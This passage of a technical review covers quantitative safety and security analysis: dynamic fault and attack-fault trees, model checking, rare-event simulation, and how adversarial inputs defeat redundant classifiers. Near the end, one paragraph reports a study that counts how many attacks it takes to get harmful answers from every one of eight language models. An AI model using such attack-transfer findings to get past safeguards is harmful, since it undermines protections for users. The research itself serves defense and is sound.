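| Attack | Attacker takes over a telemetry unit, disables protection, causes water hammer | 0.0453 | 73% |
| Mixed | Attacker disables protection, fails to raise the pressure; pipe breaks by accident | 0.000727 | 1.2% |
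| Failure | Pipe breaks by accident; sensors give a wrong reading | 0.0000186 | 0.03% |

The thesis reports the mixed share as 0.117, but its own probabilities give 0.012. The mixed sequence is 39 times as probable as the failure sequence, so even an attack abandoned halfway can contribute more to the hazard than the most likely combination of accidental failures. Kriaa concludes that the telemetry units are the most critical part because they are unguarded along the pipeline.

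These results depend heavily on the estimates. In their 2015 version, Bouissou and colleagues assumed an attack every five years instead of every three, doubled the time needed to reach a telemetry unit, and lowered each of the five success probabilities by 0.1. The probability of pollution for the same pipeline fell to about 0.02, a third of the earlier value.

They also calculated that the reflex action lowers the probability of pollution by 13 percent. The reflex action is a safety measure that an attacker also has to disable, so it is an example of mutual reinforcement. But Kriaa describes how an attacker who controls the sensor data can use it to cause the water hammer. The attacker reports a low pressure to make a pump speed up, then reports a false pressure drop at the next valve, which makes the reflex action close the valve. The tree has no separate leaf for this attack, so the 13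 percent figure is probably too favorable.

### Tools, formal semantics and limits

Analysts can draw a BDMP in KB3, an EDF program that translates the drawing into the Figaro modeling language. Two other programs, Figseq and Yams, do the calculation. Figseq follows sequences from the initial state to the top event, without constructing the whole Markov process, and drops the least probable ones. Yams simulates many random histories, which takes a long time if the top event is rare. Bouissou and colleagues report that the largest BDMP anyone had analyzed with sequence exploration had around 300 leaves. *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* (2020) mentions a prototype of another method in RiskSpectrum, a commercial package for safety analysis.

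The language has grown since 2003. The University of Twente's *BDMP Input Format* lists four types of trigger and a priority AND gate. More features leave more room for disagreement about what a diagram means, especially when parts can be repaired. For example, if a pump fails to start and a mechanic repairs it while the system still needs it, readers may disagree about whether it could fail to start again.

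Khan, Katoen and Bouissou (2020), in *A Compositional Semantics for Repairable BDMPs*, settled such questions by translating each gate, leaf and trigger into a small automaton. The automata exchange four signals (active, inactive, failed and repaired) and together define the model's behavior. In this semantics, the repaired pump faces the test again. The priority AND gate requires its left input to fail strictly before its right input, so two instantaneous failures at the same moment do not make the gate fail. Khan and colleagues calculated results with the model checker Storm and compared them with simulations in Yams. Khan and Katoen later translated BDMPs into dynamic fault trees with repairs, according to RWTH Aachen's *Paper at PRDC 2021*.

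The semantics is precise, but the times can still be unrealistic. With an exponential distribution, an attacker who has worked on a step for 99 days is no closer to finishing than one who started this morning. This may be realistic for password guessing, but not for an attacker who learns. With exponential times, the attack on the radar succeeds by day 100 with probability 0.40 if the steps run in parallel and 0.26 if they run in sequence. If each step took exactly 100 days, these probabilities would be 1 and 0. Yams can simulate other distributions, but Figseq cannot handle them.

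Attack rates are harder to estimate than failure rates, because engineers can count broken pumps but have few records of how long attackers take. Bouissou and colleagues consider this a limitation of all the dynamic models they compared, including Petri nets, and leave the study of how uncertain rates affect the results to later work. They add that BDMPs are poorly suited to systems in which objects appear, disappear or change places, as cars and pedestrians do in traffic.

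## Time in attack-fault trees and how model checkers compute it

A BDMP represents the order of events with triggers drawn across the tree, whereas Kumar and Stoelinga's *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (2017) builds order into the gates by combining the dynamic gates of fault trees with those of attack trees. A leaf can have several values, such as a cost, a duration and a chance of detection. The simple gate rules for a single measure cannot handle these together, so Kumar and Stoelinga translate the tree into input for a model checker, a program that analyzes a formal model by exploring or simulating its behavior.

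### Dynamic gates

The main dynamic gates work as follows, in the description by André, Lime and colleagues (2019), in *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees*:

| Gate | When its inputs start | When its output occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential AND (SAND) | each starts when the one to its left has succeeded | when the last input succeeds |
| Priority AND (PAND) | all start together | when all have occurred, in order from left to right |
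| Sequential OR (SOR) | each starts when the one to its left has failed | when one input succeeds |
| Spare (SPARE) | each spare part starts when the part before it breaks | when no working part is left |
| Functional dependency (FDEP) | the trigger and its dependent parts all start together | no output of its own; the trigger makes all the dependent parts fail at once |

The sequential AND and the priority AND look alike but give different results. For the two-step attack on the car's radar, a sequential AND gives a 0.26 probability of success by day 100, the same as a trigger in a BDMP. A priority AND gives 0.20, half the 0.40 of an ordinary AND gate, because both steps start on day 0 and are as likely to finish in the wrong order as in the right one.

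The sequential AND is the right gate for this attack. The priority AND suits events that can happen at any time but cause harm only if they happen in a particular order, as in the pipeline model.

A functional dependency gate is another way to draw the car's shared power supply. The power failure is the trigger, and the camera and the radar are its dependents. The gate replaces the two copies of leaf A in the second engineer's drawing, and the probability of the hazard is still 0.0199.

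### From gates to automata

A timed automaton is a finite-state machine with one or more clocks that determine when it may move from one state to another. In a stochastic timed automaton, the time spent in a state and the choice of the next transition are random. *Attack Trees for Security and Privacy in Social Virtual Reality Learning Environments* (2019) defines these automata so that the time can follow any distribution. They can therefore model a step that always takes exactly 100 days, which is a problem in Figseq.

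Every leaf and gate becomes its own automaton. In the translation by André and colleagues, the automata exchange three signals: start, success and fail. "Success" means only that the event has happened, so the automaton for a camera failure sends a success signal when the camera breaks.

In the model of the radar attack, an extra automaton above the root starts the sequential AND gate, which starts its left leaf, "get into the network". This leaf runs its clock. If it signals success, the gate starts the right leaf, "switch off the radar", and if that succeeds too, the gate signals success to the automaton above it. A fail signal from either leaf makes the gate fail at once. Each successful leaf also passes its cost to the gate, which passes the total upward, so the top automaton ends up with the cost and duration of the whole attack.

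An ordinary AND gate differs only in starting both leaves together and accepting their success signals in either order.

Kumar's thesis, *Truth or dare*, presents ATTop, a tool that automatically translates attack trees into these automata. The analyst can describe the tree in a short text file, and might specify in one line that a step takes between 50 and 100 units of time and costs $50.

The approach grew out of work on attack trees alone. *Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis via Priced Timed Automata* (2015) computed the resources an attacker needs and the attacker's best routes. The 2017 attack-fault tree model added failures and chance. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Attack Defense Trees using Stochastic Timed Automata* (2017), Jensen, Larsen and colleagues applied similar automata to attack-defense trees and modeled the attacker's behavior separately from the tree.

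### One attack step in detail

*An Attack-Fault Tree Analysis of a Movable Railroad Bridge* (Jablonski, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applies Kumar and Stoelinga's model to a swing bridge, which turns on a central pier to let ships through. The top event is that the bridge cannot move. In one attack, the attacker cuts the bridge's network connection by first gaining physical access and then damaging a cable or antenna.

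The automaton for gaining access goes through these stages, with money in thousands of dollars:

1. The attacker waits until there is enough money for the fixed cost of 20, then pays it.
2. The defender notices the attempt immediately with probability 0.4, which ends the attack.
3. Otherwise the attacker keeps working, at a cost of 2 per day, and finishes at a rate of 0.0011 per day, which means after 909 days on average. The defender can still notice the attacker during this time, at the same rate.
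4. Once finished, the step succeeds with a probability that depends on the attacker's skill, 0.9 for the strongest attacker. Success causes damage of 5.

The step in the third stage has to take some time, and the first rate is the only parameter that can determine how long. Jablonski and colleagues, however, describe both rates in that stage as detection rates.

With unlimited time and money, the strongest attacker gains access with probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. The 0.5 is the probability that the attacker finishes before being noticed. In the second step, the defender notices the attacker either immediately, with probability 0.2, or never, so this step succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The whole attack succeeds with probability 0.27 × 0.72 ≈ 0.19.

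The durations are hard to believe. Reaching the network equipment takes two and a half years on average, even though the strongest attacker is a nation state and Jablonski and colleagues point out that bridges are physically open to anyone. Their attackers differ in budget and chance of success but not in speed.

### Questions and simulated answers

Once the tree is a network of automata, an analyst can use it to find, among other things, the most likely attack path, the most costly system failure and the expected impact of an attack (Kumar and Stoelinga, 2017). Each query can include a limit on time or budget, for example "the most likely disruption within a year that costs the attacker less than $10,000". A sensitivity analysis finds the attack step that most influences a result. Kumar and Stoelinga demonstrated the method on three case studies, including the pipeline.

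Statistical model checking estimates the probability of the top event by simulating the system many times and counting the runs in which the event occurs. In each run, the program draws a random value for every duration and choice and follows the signals until the top event occurs or time runs out. If the top event occurs in 150 of 1,000 runs, the estimated probability is 0.15. Kumar and Stoelinga used UPPAAL SMC, the statistical version of a widely used model checker for timed automata.

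The number of runs depends on how accurate the estimate has to be. If N is the number of independent runs, ε the largest acceptable error and δ the acceptable chance of a larger one, it is enough that

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05) requires N ≥ 18,445 runs. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. The required number of runs does not depend on the size of the tree. A bigger tree makes each run slower, but the program never has to construct all the combined states of the automata, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of leaves.

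The formula holds for any probability and is therefore cautious. A program can often stop earlier by calculating a confidence interval as it goes. For the bridge, Jablonski and colleagues got these chances of a successful attack within ten years:

| Attacker | Budget | Success per step, digital / physical | Without detection | With detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation state | $10 million | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
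| Hacker | $5 million | 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| External attacker | $3 million | 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

They conclude that detection works best against the hacker, whose chance of success falls by 64 percent, compared with 50 percent for the external attacker. But with detection, the hacker succeeded in only 4 of 88 runs and the external attacker in 5 of 97. The 95% confidence interval for the hacker's success rate is about 1 to 11 percent, so the difference between the two attackers may well be due to chance. The external attacker also causes 51 percent more damage per successful attack when there is detection, but this may well be chance too, since the average comes from only five attacks.

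Other results are larger than the noise. When Jablonski and colleagues removed the attack that cuts the network connection, the nation state's chance of success fell from 0.341 to 0.275, while removing any other attack changed it by about 5 percent at most.

They also removed the basic failures one at a time. Failures alone stop the bridge within a year with probability 0.75, which falls to 0.56 without power failures at the motor brake. Removing one of the environmental causes (earthquakes and storms) raised the probability to 0.758. Removing a possible failure cannot make this bridge fail more often, so the increase is sampling error. It is larger than the calculated effect of several other leaves, so their ranking means little.

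### Rare events

Safety engineers usually care about much smaller probabilities than these. If the top event has a probability of one in a million, the 18,445 runs from the formula would most likely contain no case of it. The estimate would then be zero, which is within the required 0.01 of the true probability but useless to the engineers.

What matters here is the error relative to the probability itself. For a small probability p and a relative error r, the usual approximation with 95% confidence is

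N ≈ 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × r²).

Estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10 percent therefore takes about 380 million runs, of which only about 380 contain the event. At a thousand runs per second, this takes more than four days. The infusion pump's probability of 10⁻⁷ would take ten times as long. Budde's *Using statistical model checking for cybersecurity analysis* gives a steeper rule, in which the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the probability. That fits the cautious formula above, which would require about 184 trillion runs for the one-in-a-million estimate.

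Rare-event simulation gets around this in two main ways. Importance sampling changes the probabilities in the model so that the event happens more often, then corrects the result for the change. Importance splitting leaves the probabilities alone and copies the runs that come closest to the event.

Suppose the top event takes three stages, each of which follows the one before with probability 0.01. With splitting, the program first estimates how often runs reach the first stage. It then starts new runs from there to estimate how often they reach the second, and does the same for the third. Multiplying the three estimates gives the probability of the top event. In the ideal case, an error of 10 percent requires about 114,000 runs per stage, or some 340,000 in all, compared with about 380 million without splitting.

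Defining the stages used to require an expert. Budde's program FIG (Finite Improbability Generator) does it automatically. It works backward from the rare event and counts how many moves separate each state from it. States with fewer moves left count as more important. FIG then uses short trial simulations to choose the levels of importance at which to copy a run.

Budde compared FIG with ordinary simulation by giving each five minutes on the same computer. One test was a small fault tree with repairs, in which the system fails within the set time with probability 0.000265. Ordinary simulation gave a 95% confidence interval 0.000109 wide. FIG's default method gave one 0.000084 wide, and a method that derives the stages from the structure of the fault tree gave one 0.000031 wide. This last interval is 3.5 times narrower than ordinary simulation's, though Budde calls the difference almost an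 order of magnitude. Ordinary simulation would need about twelve times as many runs to match it.

The gain from splitting depends on the event having stages. If a single failure with a probability of one in a million causes the hazard, there is no intermediate state to restart from. Budde's other test was a queueing system, and he leaves security models to later work. Splitting seems well suited to attacks that take many steps, but not to a hazard that one false radio message can cause.

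### Repairs and inspections

Removing failures of the bridge's backup generator from the model lowered the yearly probability of a stoppage from 0.75 to 0.59, almost as much as any other change. Generator failures matter this much because nothing in the model can be repaired. A power cut is permanent, so the generator, which runs for 500 hours on average before it breaks, only delays the stoppage by about three weeks. If power cuts lasted one day on average (an invented figure), fewer than one in twenty would outlast the generator.

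Attack-fault-maintenance trees add repairs and inspections to attack-fault trees. *Co-engineering Safety-Security Using Statistical Model Checking* (2022) presents them along with a tool called PASST. The analyst draws the tree on a canvas and enters the failure, detection and inspection rates, and PASST analyses the tree by statistical model checking. Comparing several versions of the tree can show which parts to repair in advance and how often to inspect them. The full article, *AFMT*, demonstrates this on the oil pipeline.

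Jablonski and colleagues also found a problem with the bridge that maintenance does not solve. Many of the bridge's parts can fail only while it is moving, which it does for a few minutes at a time, and other failures can happen only while it is closed to ships. Their tree cannot represent what the bridge is currently doing, so in the model its motors and gears wear out day and night. This probably makes the 0.75 too high.

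### Unknown costs and times

Simulation needs a number for every parameter, and for attacks these numbers are often guesses. André and colleagues leave some parameters unknown and calculate which values make an attack possible. They use IMITATOR, a model checker for timed automata with unknown constants, which works through all possible behaviors at once rather than simulating them and returns conditions on the unknowns. The calculation always finishes with an exact result because their trees contain no loops. Their trees also contain no shared leaves, so the analyst would have to redraw the tree to include the car's power supply, which is a shared leaf.

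One of their examples is an attack on a smart device in a home network. The attacker can enter the network through a wired access point or by breaking the encryption key of the wireless network. The unknowns are c, the cost of finding a wired access point, and t, the longest time it could take to break the key. IMITATOR returns a condition for each route:

- By wire, the attack costs $180 + c and takes 11.5 hours.
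- By wireless, the attack costs $232 and takes between 11.5 hours and t + 1.5 hours.

Under André and colleagues' own conditions, the wired route is the right choice only if c is below $52, but they recommend it to a smart attacker whatever their time and resources. Above $52, the wireless route is cheaper, though it may take longer. A defender can use this threshold too, since making wired access points harder to find raises the cost of the attack only up to $232, as with the bribe in Schneier's safe.

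Their second example is the explosion of a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket in September 2016. The tree contains manufacturing defects in a pressure vessel, oxygen trapped or frozen near it, and the possibility that someone put the oxygen there on purpose. IMITATOR finds two kinds of sabotage, one that costs $1,700 and one whose cost is an unknown, and two accidents, which cost an attacker nothing. André and colleagues conclude that an accident is more likely because sabotage is expensive, but the results don't support this. A cost of $1,700 would hardly deter someone determined to destroy a rocket. The method also has no probabilities, as *Timed automata as a formalism for expressing security* (2022) notes, so it can show that a scenario is possible at a certain cost but not how likely it is.

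### Can users check what the automata compute?

In a static tree, anyone can look up what "minimum cost" means and check the answer by hand. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2024), in *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes*, objects that the measures in the automata-based work have no definition apart from the automata, and that its gates are described only informally. This makes it hard to judge whether a computed number measures how vulnerable the system is. He adds that the automata become too large to analyze for bigger trees. This problem mainly affects tools that explore every state, such as IMITATOR, and affects simulation less.

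An informal description of an attack can fit more than one attack time. Suppose an attack needs a followed by b, and also b followed by c, where a takes 3 days, b takes 2 and c takes 4. If the attacker performs b only once, after a, the attack takes 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 days. If the attacker may perform b twice, both sequences can run in parallel and the attack takes only 6 days. The rule "Each input starts when the one to its left has succeeded" is compatible with both interpretations. The automata encode one of them, but a user who sees only the tree and the result cannot tell which.

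According to Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, one automaton model arguably gives only a lower bound on the minimum attack time. *Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2021) avoids this problem by defining the minimum time on the tree before giving a method to calculate it. The definition also covers trees that earlier work excluded.

Automata can express much more. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg acknowledges that dynamic trees with UPPAAL's query language can be used to analyze in detail how a system behaves over time. His own alternative has only AND and OR gates, and for the pipeline he had to replace each failure rate with a fixed probability for one year. Answering a question such as "how likely is the defender to notice the attacker before the money runs out?" requires clocks, costs and detection in one model, and there is no ready-made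 formula to check the answer against.

Analysts can at least test a translation on trees small enough to solve by hand. If a tool does not return 0.20 for the priority AND and 0.26 for the sequential AND in the radar example, it has a mistake in its gates. This test does not show how the tool treats a shared step like b, so that needs a separate test.

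## Chance, choice and the independence assumption

A tool can pass both tests and still give the wrong risk if its formulas do not fit the system. Ordinary fault tree arithmetic assumes that each leaf has a fixed probability, that the leaves are independent, and that adding a defense changes neither fact. These assumptions are mostly reasonable for bearing wear, since reinforcing one bearing does not make another wear faster. An attacker, however, can choose the leaf most likely to succeed, trigger several leaves with one action, and switch to another leaf when a defense appears.

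### Two readings of an OR gate

Suppose an attacker can hide a pedestrian from a car's camera with a patterned jacket, which works with probability 0.3, or with a laser, which works with probability 0.2 (both numbers are invented). A fault tree treats these as independent chance events, so its OR gate gives a success probability of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. But an attacker who can make only one attempt will choose the jacket and succeed with probability 0.3.

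In *The marriage between safety and cybersecurity*, Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues looked at six ways of combining fault trees and attack trees, including BDMPs and Stoelinga's own attack-fault trees. They found that the analysis methods for all six ignore the difference between chance and choice at an OR gate. This is a little unfair to component fault trees, because Steiner and Liggesmeyer take the highest attack rating at an OR gate, though they don't apply this rule to probabilities.

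A joint tree therefore needs two kinds of OR gate. If the camera can also break by itself with probability 0.1, whatever the attacker chooses, then when someone attacks, the camera channel is lost with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37. Treating all three causes as chance gives 0.50, and taking the largest of the three gives 0.3. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's method based on Markov decision processes handles both choice and chance across a whole tree.

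The 0.3 is too low for an attacker who can try the laser after the jacket has failed. This attacker succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, as in the fault tree. The probability is also 0.44 for an attacker who can test both methods on an identical car and then use one that works, if a method's success depends on the car and not on luck on the day. The fault tree formula therefore suits a persistent or well-prepared attacker, as long as the jacket and the laser succeed independently of each other.

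### Attack displacement

If the manufacturer retrains the network so that the jacket works with probability only 0.05, the attacker switches to the laser and the risk falls from 0.3 to 0.2. An analyst who assumes the attacker still wears the jacket will wrongly report a risk of 0.05. Even if the retraining makes the jacket useless, the risk stays at 0.2. Schneier's safe example showed the same effect with costs. For an attacker who can try both methods, the retraining reduces the risk from 0.44 to 0.24.

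Displacement is harder to predict when attackers can learn things the defender does not know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine two attacks, A and B, with success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or the deaths from each to 200,000. The attacker can carry out only one attack and picks the one more likely to succeed.

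An attacker who cannot investigate further picks B. One who can find out whether B would work uses it if so, which has probability 0.6, and otherwise tries A. Their numbers lead to these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can investigate | Defender protects only against B | Defender protects against both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attack | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| B | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both attacks | 342,000 | 144,000 |

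Protecting only against B is best if the attacker cannot investigate, and worse otherwise. Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who does not know which row applies use robust optimization and choose the defense whose worst case is least bad, which here is protecting against both.

They also argue that the defender is safest when the attacker can investigate both attacks, because the attacker then gives up on attacks that would fail. This conflicts with their own numbers. The probability of an attack falls from 1 to 0.72, but every remaining attack succeeds, so the probability of a successful attack rises from 0.6 to 0.72. The fault tree formula also gives 0.72 for success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6.

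### Redundant learned components

Independence matters most where a design relies on redundancy. Suppose a car has two classifiers, and each misses one object in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same object one time in a million. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that if each of two independent sensing systems in an automated vehicle fails with probability p, both fail at once with probability p².

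*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses independence to reduce the testing needed to verify a target probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a safety-critical sensing mistake. Testing the whole system would take on the order of a billion examples, but about 100,000 are enough if engineers can test each subsystem separately and the errors are independent.

A single altered input can make both classifiers fail together, which violates the independence assumption. Suppose each trip has one object that matters, an attacker alters the input on one trip in 1,000, and the altered input fools both classifiers half the time. Then both miss the object with probability 0.001 × 0.5, or 5 in 10,000, which is 500 times the rate for independent errors. Yet each classifier's own miss rate may rise only from 1 to about 1.5 in 1,000, so testing each separately would hardly reveal the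 problem.

Errors can coincide without an attacker too. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found it hard to get the correlation between two networks' errors below 0.5, even with separate training data and different architectures. If each network errs with probability p and the correlation is ρ, the probability that both err is

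P(both) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both fail is again about 5 in 10,000. It stays within twice the independent figure only if the correlation is about 0.001 or less. The networks in that work were simple and processed data from the same sensor, so the 0.5 may not hold for a camera and a radar. Still, the results are a reason to measure the correlation before relying on p².

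Software engineers met this problem long before neural networks became common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and also found many shared failures. Nogueira and colleagues found that a majority vote among five AI-written programs gave less than half the improvement expected from independent failures. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports that language models' failures had average correlations of 0.29 to 0.52,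 depending on the task.

Reliability engineers usually handle shared failures with a beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its twin. The probability that both fail is then approximately

P(both) ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)².

For redundant hardware, engineers often use β values between 1 and 10 percent. Experiments described in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) suggest that using two diverse programs lowers the failure probability by one or two orders of magnitude on average. For a component that fails once in 1,000 uses, this reduction corresponds to roughly the same range of β.

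| Assumption about the two classifiers | Objects that both miss, per million |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1 |
| β = 1% | 11 |
| β = 10% | 101 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | about 500 |
| Attack on one trip in 1,000 that fools both half the time | about 500 |

A beta factor is meant for failures that nobody causes deliberately. An attacker can search for inputs that fool both classifiers, so a beta factor based on past failures is of little use for predicting what that search would find.

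### How often altered inputs transfer

An input altered to fool one network transfers if it also fools another. Using two networks of the same design gives little protection. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that attacks still transferred when the attacker had only a version of the model trained from a different random starting point.

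Attacks transfer less often between detectors of different designs, but the results vary widely. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patterned clothing on pedestrian detectors. A pattern made for one version of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, fooled another version 87 percent of the time. Patterns made for YOLO fooled Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, only 4 to 30 percent of the time. Another comparison in the same paper gives 79 percent for a pattern made with YOLO, which is hard to reconcile with the lower figures.

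The transfer rate also depends on which network the patterns were made for. In the same tests, patterns made for D-DETR, a transformer-based detector, fooled YOLO about 74 percent of the time, while patterns made for YOLO fooled D-DETR 16 to 62 percent of the time. An analyst therefore needs two transfer rates for each pair of networks, and should assume that the attacker will start from the network whose patterns transfer better.

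Other tasks show a similar spread:

- In *RAID* (2025), which tested detectors of AI-generated images, transfer mostly followed the family of architecture. Some attacks fooled two detectors from another family at most 5.5 percent of the time.
- Altered road signs in *The Outline of Deception* (2025) fooled most of the other networks up to 74 percent of the time, but transferred poorly to one with a different architecture.
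- *Vision Transformers* (2025) took patches designed for convolutional networks and tried them on vision transformers, where they worked 40 to nearly 100 percent of the time. It did not compare them with random patches, so part of this effect may have nothing to do with the design of the patches.

An accident can also make a weak attack stronger. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches not optimized for object detectors lowered the accuracy scores of five detectors by only 3 to 4 points out of 100. Together with natural image noise, they lowered the scores by 16 to 21 points. The comparison has no figures for noise alone, so it is unclear how much the patches contributed to the larger drop.

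An attack that transfers poorly between networks is also easier to notice, because two networks that normally agree will disagree if an input fools only one of them. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses such inconsistencies as a sign of attack.

In the example with two classifiers, suppose an altered input always fools the classifier the attacker made it for. If the transfer rate is 87 percent, both classifiers miss about 870 objects per million. If it is 4 percent, both miss about 41. Choosing different architectures could therefore reduce joint misses under this attack by a factor of about twenty, but there would still be about 41 times as many as independence predicts.

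A determined attacker may also achieve higher rates than these. In the malware study, attackers could raise the transfer rate by training several models of their own and looking for an input that fooled all of them. With enough models, this was almost as effective as attacking the target directly. Fusing camera and laser-scanner data does not guarantee independence either. In *Agent-OBJ* (2026), one altered object fooled a camera detector and a fusion model at once in 54 to 66 percent of cases, even after the researchers replaced one of the two models.

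*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures shared weakness by counting how many different attacks it takes to defeat every model in a group. For eight language models from five developers, it took 5.4 attacks on average to get a harmful answer from every model. After the models were further trained on the outputs of a single model, DeepSeek-R1, it took 4.1, and after they were trained on outputs of Claude Opus 4.6 as well, it took 3.8. In a smaller experiment with classifiers of handwritten digits, training on one teacher's labels also reduced the number of attacks needed, although each classifier was individually about as hard to fool as before. Two pedestrian detectors could acquire a common weakness in the same way if their makers used the same network to label the training images.

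### The dispute over attack probabilities

The figure of one attacked trip in 1,000 was invented, and people disagree about whether any such figure can be meaningful. The main dispute was about terrorism. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of biological attacks, relying largely on estimated probabilities. A committee of the National Research Council objected that terrorists observe defenses and adapt. It wanted attack probabilities to be calculated from a model of the attackers' decisions instead of being estimated and used as inputs.

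Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the estimates. They used a common formula:

risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences.

In some models, the probability of attack is a frequency. Kriaa, for example, assumes an attack on the pipeline every three years. Ezell and colleagues treat the probability as a degree of belief. They admit that absolute values are very difficult to obtain, but argue that experts can compare attacks more easily, for example by judging whether a bomb that spreads radioactive material is more likely than an improvised nuclear device.

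They also argue that numbers prevent misunderstandings. In 1951 a US intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of those responsible for the report, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favor, but the State Department had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

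To account for adaptation, Ezell and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities under the current defenses and reassessing them whenever the defenses change. They suggest showing decision-makers both the old and new estimates, because it is almost impossible to know whether terrorists have noticed a new defense.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, had already criticized the formula, partly because it leaves out correlations among its three factors. For example, an attack may be more likely because it would succeed. He recommended predicting the attacker's best response to each defense and then choosing the defense that leaves the defender best off. For the car, retraining the network leaves a risk of 0.2, because the attacker switches to the laser. Shielding the camera so that the laser works with probability 0.05 leaves a risk of 0.3,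 because the attacker still uses the jacket. If the manufacturer can afford only one of these defenses, it should retrain the network.

Brown and Cox add that publishing an estimate can make it wrong. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they will probably fail. The middle attack then becomes the most likely. If the attacker instead chooses whichever attack the experts rank highest, that attack becomes the most likely even if the ranking was random.

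Keeping the ranking secret would prevent both problems, but it does not help with another of their examples, which uses invented records of past attacks:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Poorly trained | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as well as A for both groups. A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because the well-trained attackers nearly always used it. A defender who sees only that row will protect against A and push those attackers toward B.

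Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already take into account what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot take into account knowledge they do not have. This seems right, but their own approach has the same problem, since predicting an attacker's best response requires knowing the attacker's goals and options. Their examples prove that the formula can fail but do not show that it usually does.

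The two positions justify different uses of the numbers in a tree. Degrees of belief can support a ranking of the attacks on a car as it is now. They can show how much a new defense helps only after someone reassesses all the attacks, including those the defense does not directly affect. Comparing a total with a legal or engineering limit on accidents per hour requires something closer to a frequency. Stoelinga and colleagues consider historical data of little value for this because hackers keep changing their targets and strategies.

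Cox's approach can justify a statement such as "an attacker who has a jacket and a laser, and time for one attempt, succeeds with probability 0.2". Such a statement is useful for choosing defenses, but it can't provide the number of accidents per year because it doesn't include how often anyone attacks.

Some decisions can be made without knowing exactly how often attacks occur. If someone attacks a fraction *a* of trips, the two classifiers both miss the object with a probability of about 0.000001 + 0.5 × *a*. Attacks contribute more than independent errors when *a* exceeds two in a million. A manufacturer that wants to rely on the one-in-a-million figure therefore needs good reason to believe that *a* is well below two in a million.

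## Combining failure probabilities with attacker cost

A defender usually wants to know how quickly an attacker's chance of success grows with the attacker's budget, which may be a fixed amount of money or the time for one attempt. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's 2024 method computes this for a whole attack-fault tree. Each basic failure has a probability, and each attack step has a cost in money, time or other resources. The resulting Pareto front gives, for each budget, the highest probability with which the attacker can cause the top event. Both measures describe the attacker, whereas Copae and colleagues' front for attack-defense trees sets the defender's spending against the attacker's.

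### Strategies and what the attacker can observe

An attacker who knows that a car's radar is dead needs only the laser. The best attack therefore depends on what the attacker can find out before acting. For each attack step *a*, the analyst defines a set Q_a of the failures whose status the attacker knows when deciding whether to perform *a*. The sets must be nested, so that the attacker knows at least as much at each decision as at the one before.

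A strategy specifies whether the attacker performs each attack step, for every combination of failures they may have observed by then. For example, the attacker might dazzle the camera if the radar has failed and otherwise do nothing. If the attacker cannot observe any failures, a strategy is just a set of attack steps, as in an ordinary attack tree.

Let x be the combination of failures that occurs, and σ(x) the steps that strategy σ then takes. Three numbers describe the strategy:

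- Its success probability is the probability that x and σ(x) together cause the top event.
- Its maximum cost is the cost of σ(x) for whichever x makes it most expensive.
- Its expected cost is the average cost of σ(x), with each x weighted by its probability.

The maximum suits an attacker with one target and a fixed budget, while the average suits one who wants to attack many similar systems cheaply. The failures are independent, as in ordinary fault tree analysis.

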